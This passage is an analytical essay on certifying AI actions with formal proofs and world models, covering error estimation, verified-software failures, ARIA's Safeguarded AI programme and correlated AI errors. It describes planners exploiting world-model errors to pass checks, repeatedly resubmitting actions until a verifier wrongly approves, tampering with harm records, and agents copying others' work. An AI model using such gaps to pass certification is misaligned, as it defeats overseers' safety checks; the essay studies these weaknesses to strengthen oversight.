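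It is also hard to see what evidence could establish ε. N steps without an error can only show that the error rate is below about 3/N, so showing that ε is at most 1 in a billion would take three billion error-free steps, or 95 years at one step a second. A simulator could run the steps faster, but it would only test one model against another. The steps would also have to represent future conditions. A year of mild weather provides 31 million steps but hardly any information about ice storms. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations, and they mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars after getting used to them. They proposed proofs because they judged tests insufficient, but estimating ε from operating data would depend on the same kind of tests.

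### When the argument itself may be wrong

The formulas above treat every error in the model as a breach of the specification, although many errors do no harm. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the two. They observe that a calculated risk is really the risk given that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

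P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a certificate puts the risk of a blackout from one command at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the world model is inadequate, and a 1 in 100 chance of a blackout if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 = about 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the certified figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. A better proof that lowered the certified risk to 1 in a trillion would leave the total practically unchanged. Halving the chance that the model is inadequate would halve it.

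Both of the added numbers are guesses, and Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values are rarely available. As a rough guide to the chance of a flaw, they use an analysis of biomedical journals, which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower limit because an argument can be seriously flawed without being retracted. Retraction rates are weak evidence about models of power grids, but they make it hard to defend a figure such as 1 in a billion for the chance of a flaw. The other added number, 1 in 100, is even less certain, and would be too low if the AI system's search for actions that pass tended to find the model's mistakes.

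When the calculated risk is 1 in a billion, allowing for flaws in the argument raises the total risk, because almost any value for the risk under a flawed argument is higher than that. If the calculated risk is moderate, the extra uncertainty might lower the total as easily as raise it.

Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into three parts. The background theory must be adequate (T), the model built from it must be adequate (M), and the calculations must be correct (C):

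P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Formal proof addresses the last part, the calculation, and can greatly reduce the chance of error there. Studies of hospital drug charts put the rate of dose errors at about 1 to 2 per cent, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. A search routine in the standard Java library contained a bug for nine years before anyone noticed. Suppose P(T) is 0.9999, P(M | T) is 0.999 and P(C) is 0.99. The chance of a flaw is then about 1.1 per cent. If a machine-checked proof raises P(C) to almost 1, that chance falls to about 0.11 per cent, and further work on the proof cannot reduce it below that.

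Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument can reduce this remainder. The grid operator could require certificates from two world models built by different teams. If each model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being inadequate, and the chances were independent, there would be a 1 in a million chance that both were inadequate. But the chances would not be independent if both models took their line ratings from the same database.

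### What the remedies assume

Dalrymple and colleagues propose several ways to make a guarantee less dependent on one exact model. The most direct is to use a set of models and require the proof to hold for all of them. In the grid example, the set might let either remaining line take anything from 45 to 55 per cent of the load. The worst case is then 0.55 × 700 = 385 MW, and the command still passes. An improbable but dangerous model counts in full under this method, whereas a weighted average would discount it. The method assumes that the set includes the true model, so if one line really takes 60 per cent, the certificate is as wrong as before.

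People are harder to model than power lines. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and note that an accurate one would amount to a general AI. To avoid predicting people's choices, they suggest a nondeterministic model, which lists what each person might do without assigning probabilities. The proof then has to cover every combination. But suppose the city's residents could draw 1,500 MW by switching everything on at once. Two lines would carry 750 MW each, and three would carry 500 MW each, so neither switching off the third line nor leaving it on could get a certificate. To prove anything useful, engineers have to rule out some behaviour as unrealistic, and the proof then depends on that judgement.

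Conservative over-approximation extends the idea to the whole model, which must allow everything the real system could do and may allow more. Engineers must therefore know which simplifications are conservative. For example, high demand is the worst case for overloading a power line, but low demand can raise the voltage too far. A model that always assumes high demand is therefore conservative for overloads and optimistic for overvoltage. Nuclear analysts have the same difficulty with bounding analyses. A model also can't over-approximate an effect that engineers left out of it.

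Among these remedies, only run-time monitoring can detect an assumption that fails after certification. A monitor compares what happens with what the model allows and, if they disagree, hands control to a simpler backup system. If the monitor detects one line carrying 420 MW just after the third line goes off, the backup can switch the third line back on. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that shutting down is often unsafe, as it would be for the controller of a moving car. Ammann therefore proposes certifying the main controller, monitor and backup together as one system.

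A monitor with a backup works if the error shows up in something the monitor measures, early enough for the backup to act. It suits line loads, which engineers can measure continuously. It does not help if the only sign of the error is the accident, or if the action cannot be reversed, such as releasing an engineered organism. The backup also needs its own model. In the plan that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch for self-driving cars, the backup's model makes weaker assumptions and the backup guarantees less. This is sensible, but the backup's model would also need to include a crew standing next to the third line when the backup switches it on again.

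### Bayesian bounds on harm

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the Dalrymple paper, has worked on a guarantee that uses data to decide which models to consider. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unidentified member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. The action's true risk can't exceed the highest risk that any member predicts, but a committee that always followed the highest prediction would never approve anything. Bengio and colleagues therefore exclude theories that the data have made sufficiently implausible.

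The simpler result covers independent observations from the same distribution. It uses a cautious theory, the one with the highest product of its probability given the data and the probability of harm it predicts. After enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than this theory predicts, but the theorem does not specify how many are enough.

A stronger result drops the requirement of independent observations. The analyst lists the theories from most to least probable given the data. A theory stays in consideration if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. The guarantee is that if

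α < δ × (starting probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in consideration at every step. The highest risk that any remaining theory predicts is then an upper limit on the true risk.

Suppose four theories of the grid make different predictions about one command:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted probability of a blackout |
|---|---|---|
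| A | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.0999 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.9 |

The weighted average is about 0.0023. Suppose the analyst wants 95 per cent confidence, so δ is 0.05, and thinks the true theory had a starting probability of 0.01. Then α must be just under 0.0005, which excludes D and puts the limit on the risk at 0.01. But if the true theory might have started at 0.001, α must be just under 0.00005, which keeps D in and raises the limit to 0.9. The analyst chose the starting probabilities but doesn't know which theory is true, so whether the command goes ahead depends on a guess about how low the true theory's starting probability might have been.

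Both results also require the true theory to be on the list with a starting probability above zero. If it is not, and the observations are independent, the probabilities converge on whichever listed theories are statistically closest to the truth, as in Bayesian model averaging. The resulting limit then applies to those theories, not to the real world. Bengio and colleagues list the need for one fully correct theory among their open problems, along with the amount of computing the calculations require and the errors of any neural network that approximates them.

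The rules were tested on an artificial gambling problem. An agent chose among ten options, each with an unknown average reward, and the game ended in an "explosion" if a reward exceeded a threshold. There were 1,024 theories, all equally probable at the start, and one of them was true by construction. Over 10,000 games, the rule with a very small α rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as the ordinary weighted average. Since the true theory started with a probability of 1 in 1,024, the guarantee is uninformative unless α is below about 0.001. The experiment illustrates the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but it can't show what happens when the true theory is missing from the list.

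The data may also fit two theories of harm equally well. One counts an event as harm when harm occurs, and the other when the system records it. Their predictions are identical as long as the recording works, so data from normal operation cannot favour the right one. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories in consideration, which a small enough α is likely to do. The rule can then reject the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the theory based on actual harm counts tampering as harm.

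### What failed in verified software

Formal proofs have been used in programming long enough that there is some evidence of where verified systems fail. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three programs with machine-checked proofs that let several computers keep consistent copies of the same data. It found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it with damaged, lost and repeated messages.

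| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It did not require that the system carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault could make the tools accept an incorrect program |
| Interface between the verified code and the rest of the computer | 11 | The code assumed that a request always arrives in one piece |

They spent more than eight months looking specifically for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. The proofs therefore worked where they applied, on a notoriously difficult part of the design, and the failures came from assumptions about everything around that part.

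Some of these errors had serious consequences. The algorithm in one program, Chapar, was designed for a reliable network, but the program sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data, and one lost message could stop a server from ever showing later updates. In another program, Verdi, a user could hide extra commands inside an ordinary request.

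Fonseca and colleagues caution that they studied only three research prototypes and did not look for faults in the operating systems or hardware, so the proportions in the table may not apply elsewhere. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* explains that programs built from a formally specified protocol can also contain bugs, because programmers can make errors in turning the specification into code and specifications are rarely complete. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also credits the formal specification with preventing far more bugs than remain.

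Other evidence is more favourable. Ammann reports that seL4, a small verified operating-system core, held up when a US defence programme had experts attack real systems that used it, including a crewed helicopter. But attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite these attacks as a reason to extend proofs down to the chips.

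In all these cases, the world model mostly described other software and computer networks. Experienced programmers made wrong assumptions about these systems even though people had designed and documented them. Someone modeling a city's electricity users would have no such documentation.

### Cheaper proofs and ARIA's change of course

Until recently, the main obstacle to verification was the labour of writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to remove this obstacle, and argued that an AI system's fabrications would do little harm because the checker rejects any invalid proof. One demanding test is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 2024, a community project led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London began putting it into a form that computers can check, and planned to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Tianyi Peng, a researcher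 at the company, set out to test its model Claude on the same task.

Faster progress in AI has already changed the largest public programme in this field, Safeguarded AI, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in 2024 under David Dalrymple. It aimed to show that AI could control valuable systems under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the agency stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for this work because Dalrymple had come to expect that ordinary frontier models would acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

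By May 2026 Nora Ammann was directing the programme, which had moved the £18 million meant for specialised AI into tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. Ammann considered timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

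ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the quicker feedback available in information technology, not to doubts about world models. But the change also moves the work to where world models are easiest to get right. A firewall's specification covers messages between computers, while a certificate for a grid command also has to cover weather, ageing equipment and people. The programme still intends to work on systems like the grid later. For scientific models of, say, climate or epidemics, Ammann suggests that proofs may have to establish consistency instead of correctness.

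In Ammann's plan, as AI systems produce more proofs, trust concentrates in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people still have to audit. The programme is funding tools that look for hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples. In Ord and colleagues' terms, AI is making correct calculation easier, so a larger share of the remaining risk is that the model is inadequate. More proofs also mean more certificates to audit. Unless auditing tools improve as quickly as proof generation, each set of assumptions may get less attention than it did when proofs were rare.

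### Whether proof only moves the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, had made a similar point more sharply in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds accepts formal verification as one method among several, but tells supporters of world models that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort into asking directly what could go wrong and why.

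Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) illustrates the objection with examples such as the Perseverance Mars rover. A verification tool showed that the rover's landing software had no bugs that would make it fail, but not that the parachute or the computer's transistors would work. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Eliminating every software fault would therefore reduce the failure rate from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

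For more complex systems, Dickson doubts that anyone can build the model at all. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a simplified cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Initial conditions are also hard to measure. Google researchers took years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the work produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson concludes that nobody will soon prove that a DNA sequence is harmless to people.

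A commenter on the post replied that Dickson's objection addresses a harder task than the one proposed. The reply is only partly right. Dalrymple and colleagues do give narrower examples, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and a machine that compares each order with a fixed list needs no model of the human body. But the same paper also proposes an AI system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a limit. That system would need a model of how sequences cause disease, so Dickson's objection applies to it.

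Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them and not a slightly different one with a hidden fault. Ammann lists this as an open problem. Dickson expected AI to help with proving but saw little sign that it would soon help with modelling. The events behind ARIA's change of course bear out the prediction about proving but are not evidence about the one on modelling.

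Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits as well as practical ones. One result is that when an AI system must verify the meaning of its own output, even simplified versions of the problem are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But engineers can often design a particular system so that it is easy to verify. NP-completeness is less of an obstacle than model error, which would remain even if every proof were instant.

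Dalrymple and colleagues have two replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. One is that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a planner needs to predict accurately only what affects the plan's success, and it can correct its course along the way. A safety certificate must also cover side effects, and it must do so before the action is taken. The AI system's knowledge may also be in a form that no human can audit.

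Their other reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the strongest answer to Hatfield-Dodds, because moving a problem is useful if it ends up somewhere smaller and easier to inspect. Fonseca and colleagues found that the parts of the verified systems that contained the bugs were typically a few hundred lines of code, and that a testing tool aimed at those parts could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

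The assumptions behind a certificate for a grid command would make up a much larger model, and stating them does not ensure that they hold. Chapar's algorithm, for example, was designed for a reliable network, but its programmers ran it on an unreliable one.

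## Which difficulties carry over to AI world models

No AI system has yet worked for years under safety certificates of this kind, so there is no accident record. But the nuclear and engineering record supports four predictions about the world models behind such certificates. Studies of AI systems doing related work, such as analysing data, writing programs and planning a robot's movements, also provide some evidence on each.

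### Independent models will disagree

The first prediction is that people or AI systems that model the same thing separately will get very different answers. When teams of human analysts assessed one ammonia store, their estimates of accident frequency differed by a factor of up to about 25,000, largely because they made different assumptions.

AI analysts disagree for the same reason. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents running Anthropic's Claude models the same ten years of records for one stock-market fund and six hypotheses to test about its market. For trading volume, the middle half of the annual growth estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points. Whether the agents measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95 per cent of the variance. Among agents who made the same choice, the middle half spanned no more than 0.25 points. For market efficiency,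 the typical answer reversed direction depending on which of two ways the agents computed one statistic.

In that experiment the agents could choose what to measure. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) instead told agents exactly which quantity to estimate. In about 5,000 runs on three datasets the agents still reached conflicting conclusions, and on one dataset they disagreed about whether an effect was positive or negative. Agents told to hunt for support for the hypothesis found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible. An AI auditor screened out invalid analyses, but the instructions still shifted the results of those that passed. A developer who wants a certificate could therefore ask for a favourable world model and get one that looks as defensible as any other.

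This is strong evidence that AI systems make different defensible choices. It is weaker evidence about how far world models would differ, because none of these agents built one. The agents all started from the same data, but whoever builds a world model also has to decide what to include, and the ammonia teams differed a great deal over that.

### Tests will cover ordinary conditions

A world model's tests will come mostly from normal operation, while the actions that most need a certificate are unusual. Engineers call this the gap between a model's validation domain and its application domain. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that has learned to navigate a warehouse from experience in the main corridor. The robot discovers a shortcut that it has rarely used, and its world model predicts that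 the shortcut is safe because the robot has never met the forklifts that drive there.

Delgrange would have the verifier mark such a route as uncertified. This requires an estimate of how reliable the model is in each part of the warehouse, and Delgrange notes that current estimates often assume that the robot has explored everywhere. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, describes the same difficulty for self-driving cars. A car validated in good visibility has to detect when visibility gets worse and assess what that means for safety.

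Those are illustrations, but *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports measurements. In its experiments, a robot's planner chose actions using a scorer, a program trained on labelled examples to judge which behaviour is better. One scorer was right on 88 per cent of held-out test examples, but its scores for the actions the planner was considering had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true values. Another scorer had a correlation of only 0.08 on its labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's candidates. Ordinary test results could therefore overstate or understate how well a scorer judged the planner's candidates. The experiment does not test a world model directly, because a scorer judges outcomes rather than predicting them. But a world model's test data can differ from the planner's candidates in the same way.

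This prediction is the most likely of the four to hold, because it barely depends on how AI systems work. Test data describe what has already happened, but a capable system will sometimes propose something new.

### Reviewers will settle on conventional models

Nuclear analysts who settle on a consensus model need not consider alternatives. The AI agents in Gao and Xiao's experiment reached a similar consensus in its later stages. The spread of their estimates hardly changed when each agent revised its report after reading a written review by another AI system, but it collapsed after each agent saw the five highest-rated reports. Gao and Xiao attribute most of this collapse to agents copying the choices in those reports rather than reaching them by analysis. The agreement was therefore not evidence that the choices were right.

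A regulator could produce the same effect by publishing a few approved world models as examples, and would have good reasons to do so, since familiar models are quicker to check and make certificates comparable. The support for this prediction is only moderate, because it concerns institutions that do not exist yet and because, in the experiment, written reviews that gave criticism without a model answer did not make AI analysts conform.

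### Expert review will be slower than the actions

The most careful procedure for judging rival models, a SSHAC study of earthquake hazard, takes about four years. An AI system that controls a power grid may act every second. Experts can't repeat such a review for each action, so the fourth prediction is certain as stated. The problem is less serious than it seems, because experts can review a world model once, and a small program can then check any number of proofs against it.

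The drawback is that the experts approve the model without knowing which actions people will later use it to justify. They might reasonably accept a simple treatment of line temperatures for routine switching and never learn that the system later relied on it during a heatwave. They also have to repeat at least part of the review whenever the grid changes.

AI systems could do some of this work faster. Gao and Xiao built what is in effect an automated sensitivity study. One AI agent lists the choices that a published study could have made differently, a second rejects the invalid ones, a third recalculates the result under the rest, and a fourth checks the calculations. They applied it to ten studies from a management journal, and each took some hours and cost tens of dollars. Five of the ten papers described a result as robust when the study's own data did not support that description. The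 method is fast and cheap enough to use before approving any important world model. Like nuclear sensitivity studies, however, it covers only the alternatives that somebody, in this case an AI agent, thinks of.

### Whether many AI-written models would help

If AI systems can write world models cheaply, a regulator could commission fifty and compare them. Software engineers tried a similar idea decades ago, called N-version programming. Several teams write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority output. If three versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and fail independently, then two or more fail on the same input only about 3 times in a million.

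*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, concluded more generally in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never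 fail.

Programs can fail together even if their authors never meet, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 99 per cent of inputs are easy and no program fails on them, while on the other 1 per cent each program has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. Each program still fails on 1 input in 1,000 overall. But the probability that two given programs fail on the same input is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

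which is 100 times the 1 in a million that independence would give.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entrance test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many made the same geometry mistake. To find the smallest circle enclosing three points, they used the circle through all three, which can be larger.

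Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority of three on 131. But one program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and two others can easily outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because voting doesn't remove errors that most of the group share. The figures are almost exactly what one would get if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A random group of three would then contain at least two of those programs 31 per cent of the time, and 0.31 × 419 is about 131.

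*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on 224 programming-contest problems with precise specifications, so the ambiguities in the old specification are probably not the whole explanation. Taking the majority answer of five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same language model, the share fell to 24 per cent. Failures coincided even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem permits, which is a problem for certificates because a second opinion would be most useful in extreme conditions.

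Language models also share errors when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting could not reliably identify which model was right.

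Forecasts allow a rough calculation of what extra models are worth. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three well-known language models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair has an error correlation of r, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by

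r + (1 − r) ÷ n

If three models' errors have a correlation of 0.77, their average has about 85% of the error variance of a single model, so the three are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Adding more such models can't raise this above 1 ÷ 0.77, or 1.3. For human forecasters with a correlation of 0.2, the limit is 5. Some of the correlation between forecasting errors comes from events that surprise everybody, so 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share misconceptions.

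These models are older than the best ones of late 2026, and the studies conflict on whether better models share fewer errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models fail in more distinctive ways, although repeated attempts by the same model still fail together. They could both be right, because the first study measured whether models choose the same wrong answer and the second measured whether they fail the same test.

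AI systems can disagree widely and still share errors, because they disagree about choices they all recognise, such as whether to use dollars or shares, while none of them notices the mistakes they have in common. Although Gao and Xiao's agents disagreed widely, they explored a narrower range of methods than human researchers had. They were also not independent by default, since in trial runs without isolated computers some agents found and copied other agents' work.

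Fifty AI-written world models would expose many disputable assumptions, and a majority vote across them would override an occasional blunder. Requiring an action to pass under all fifty would be safer than a vote, because failure under any one model could block the action. But if all fifty leave out the forklifts, none can show that an action is unsafe because of them. An AI reviewer has the same limit. Kim and colleagues found that a language model that grades others overrates the less accurate ones because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself.

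### A planner finds the model's errors

An AI system's planner compares many possible actions and keeps the one that the world model rates best. An action can get a good rating because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and the longer the planner searches, the more actions it can find that the model overrates. Nothing in a reactor searches for gaps in its PRA. An owner may choose the more convenient of two seal models, but that choice doesn't change how the seals behave.

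Suppose a planner can choose among 1,000 actions, each with a true risk of 1 in 1,000. The model's ratings have independent errors with a standard deviation of one power of ten, so about two-thirds of them are within a factor of ten of the truth. If the errors follow a normal distribution in powers of ten, the lowest of 1,000 errors averages −3.24. The action that the model rates safest then appears to have a risk of about

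0.001 × 10^(−3.24) = 6 in 10 million

which is roughly 1,700 times too low. The model is as likely to overstate a risk as to understate it. The bias comes entirely from the search, and grows with it:

| Actions compared | Apparent risk of the one rated safest | Understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 in 100,000 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 6 in 10 million | 1,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 73,000 |

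If a certificate required a risk below 1 in 100,000, about 23 of the 1,000 actions would appear to qualify, although none does.

Real actions differ in their true risk, so the search does help find safer ones. Suppose the true risks also vary by one power of ten around 1 in 1,000. The action with the best rating among 1,000 would typically have a true risk of about 5 in a million, far lower than most, but an apparent risk of about 3 in 100 million. A flawed model can thus rank actions well, which is all a planner needs, and still be very wrong about how safe the chosen action is, which is what a certificate depends on.

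An error that affects every action, such as one wrong line rating in the model, doesn't favor any action over the others. When three-quarters of the error variance is common to all 1,000 actions, the search understates the risk of the action it selects by a factor of about 42 instead of 1,700. The common error remains, however, and would typically shift every risk estimate in the same direction by a factor of about seven.

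Errors that two models share make matters worse, because they make a second model less useful for checking the chosen action. A second model with independent errors will typically estimate the action's risk at about 1 in 1,000, which exposes the mistake. But if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the second model will typically estimate the risk at about 4 in a million, which is still 270 times too low and appears to confirm that the action is fairly safe. Even an independent second model stops being a proper check once the planner can search for actions that both models rate as safe.

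### What happens in learned world models

In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list this preference for over-optimistic predictions among the main ways a model's errors become unsafe decisions. They also warn that a system that uses the same data and internal representations to predict and to evaluate can fail at both at once.

Experiments in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) show this effect. In one task, a simulated agent has to get through a door in a wall to reach a goal shown in a picture. A standard planner draws 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, draws new sequences that resemble those, and repeats. Its plan worked in 56 per cent of the problems after 11 rounds but in only 39 per cent after 30, the standard number, even though the predicted outcome kept improving over those 30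 rounds. After 60 rounds, the plan worked in 28 per cent.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was 8 per cent or less. The models' own predictions were almost no help in identifying these failures, because the failing plans looked about as good as the successful ones. Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data helped on the wall task, but not on a task where a robot arm moves a cube, because there the planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model mispredicted.

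*Goodhart in the Planner* helps isolate the cause by comparing learned scorers with a perfect one. Searching harder with learned scorers made the robot perform worse on every task except one, while searching harder with a perfect scorer maintained or improved performance on every task except one. So the search itself was mostly harmless, and the damage came from combining it with an imperfect scorer. The paper attributes part of the damage to the "optimizer's curse", the bias in the 1,000-action example.

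*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that if the set of possible policies is large enough, practically every imperfect model is exploitable, apart from trivial cases. The definition is very strict, though, because one reversed pair makes a model exploitable, however small the difference and whether or not a planner would ever find it. For a relaxed version of the definition, the paper derives a planning horizon within which a model is safe.

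The evidence is mixed. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares planners that sample actions with one that also uses the model's gradients, which show how to change an action to improve its rating. All the planners were too optimistic by nearly the same amount, and there was no sign that the one using gradients exploited the model's errors more than the others did, even though gradients could lead a planner straight to those errors.

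Partial remedies exist. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states and penalised plans whose actions did not match, which raised success on the wall task from 39 to 76 per cent. Some of the original errors came from wrong position labels in the training data, and correcting them and retraining the model gave a success rate of 82 per cent. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a planner that considers only actions close to those in its data, which reduces but does not eliminate exploitation of the model.

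None of these planners had to prove anything, so the experiments do not show how often a false certificate would result. An action would be less likely to pass by luck if the proof had to cover a whole set of models. But an AI system that searches for actions with a valid proof would still tend to find ones that pass because of something every model in the set leaves out. The evidence for this difficulty is strong for learned world models and weaker for small hand-written models, which may contain few errors to find.

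### Where AI has the advantage

Some of the difficulties of modeling reactors do not apply to AI, at least when it acts in software, because the rules of a software environment are exact and engineers can read them. If an AI system proposes to change a database, engineers can use the database program itself as the world model and run the command on a copy first. Everything outside the copy remains uncertain, and the bugs in formally verified systems likewise turned up outside the parts that had been verified.

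Trials are also easy to repeat. Ron and colleagues ran each of their 48 programs a million times. A million independent trials without a failure would support a failure rate below about 3 in a million, whereas the world's reactors have accumulated only about 20,000 years of operation in seven decades. Tian and colleagues suggest running a planner on about 50 problems and executing its plan after every round of the search, to see whether longer searches make its plans worse. They could do this because their agents' environment was itself a simulator. A grid operator who tested plans in a simulator would again be comparing one model with another.

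Feedback on predictions comes quickly in many settings. An error in the predicted load on a power line shows up within seconds, while an error about the metal in a reactor may take decades to appear. Fast feedback helps with errors that recur in normal operation, but much less with errors about rare events such as ice storms.

Developers can also narrow the domain. A system that may only switch certain lines on and off needs a smaller world model, which leaves fewer opportunities for omissions. A short list of permitted actions also limits the search and therefore the bias it creates.

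Finally, a verifier that is uncertain about an action can refuse it, whereas the people who assess an existing reactor have to produce some estimate of its risk. Delgrange describes a cautious rule of this kind, in which a system keeps its current policy unless a new one is certified as an improvement under every model that fits the data. So far, such methods need a lot of data and work only in small, simple environments.

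Refusal protects less if the planner can try again. In the example with a limit of 1 in 100,000, the model wrongly approves about 2.3 per cent of actions. A planner that submits a new action after each refusal will get a wrong approval after about 44 attempts on average. The verifier would have to count the attempts and become stricter as they add up. Refusing every action can also be unsafe, since a grid can fail if nobody may adjust it.

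These advantages mostly occur together. A firewall has exact rules, fast feedback and a narrow task. It is easy to test, and it can block a message with little harm. An AI system that manages a hospital or releases an organism has few of these advantages.

### Models of AI's risk to society

Researchers have already built PRA models that estimate the risk an AI system poses to society, such as the yearly damage from cyberattacks that it makes easier. These estimates can inform decisions about releasing the system or adding safeguards. A world model for certification instead has to predict what one action will do. The two kinds of model share several difficulties, but the same error can matter more in one than in the other.

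*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the nuclear method needs changes. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way engineers divide a power station into generators, transformers and breakers. An AI system may also discover new ways to fail. The paper compares assessing an AI system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation.

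In their version, assessors work through a list covering what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and what it could affect. They trace paths from these features to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. For each risk they choose a band of likelihood and a band of severity, often a power of ten wide, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. Where there are no failure data, bands reflect what assessors know better than precise figures would, and the list should help them find risks they would otherwise forget. Completeness uncertainty remains, because a path that nobody traces gets no band.

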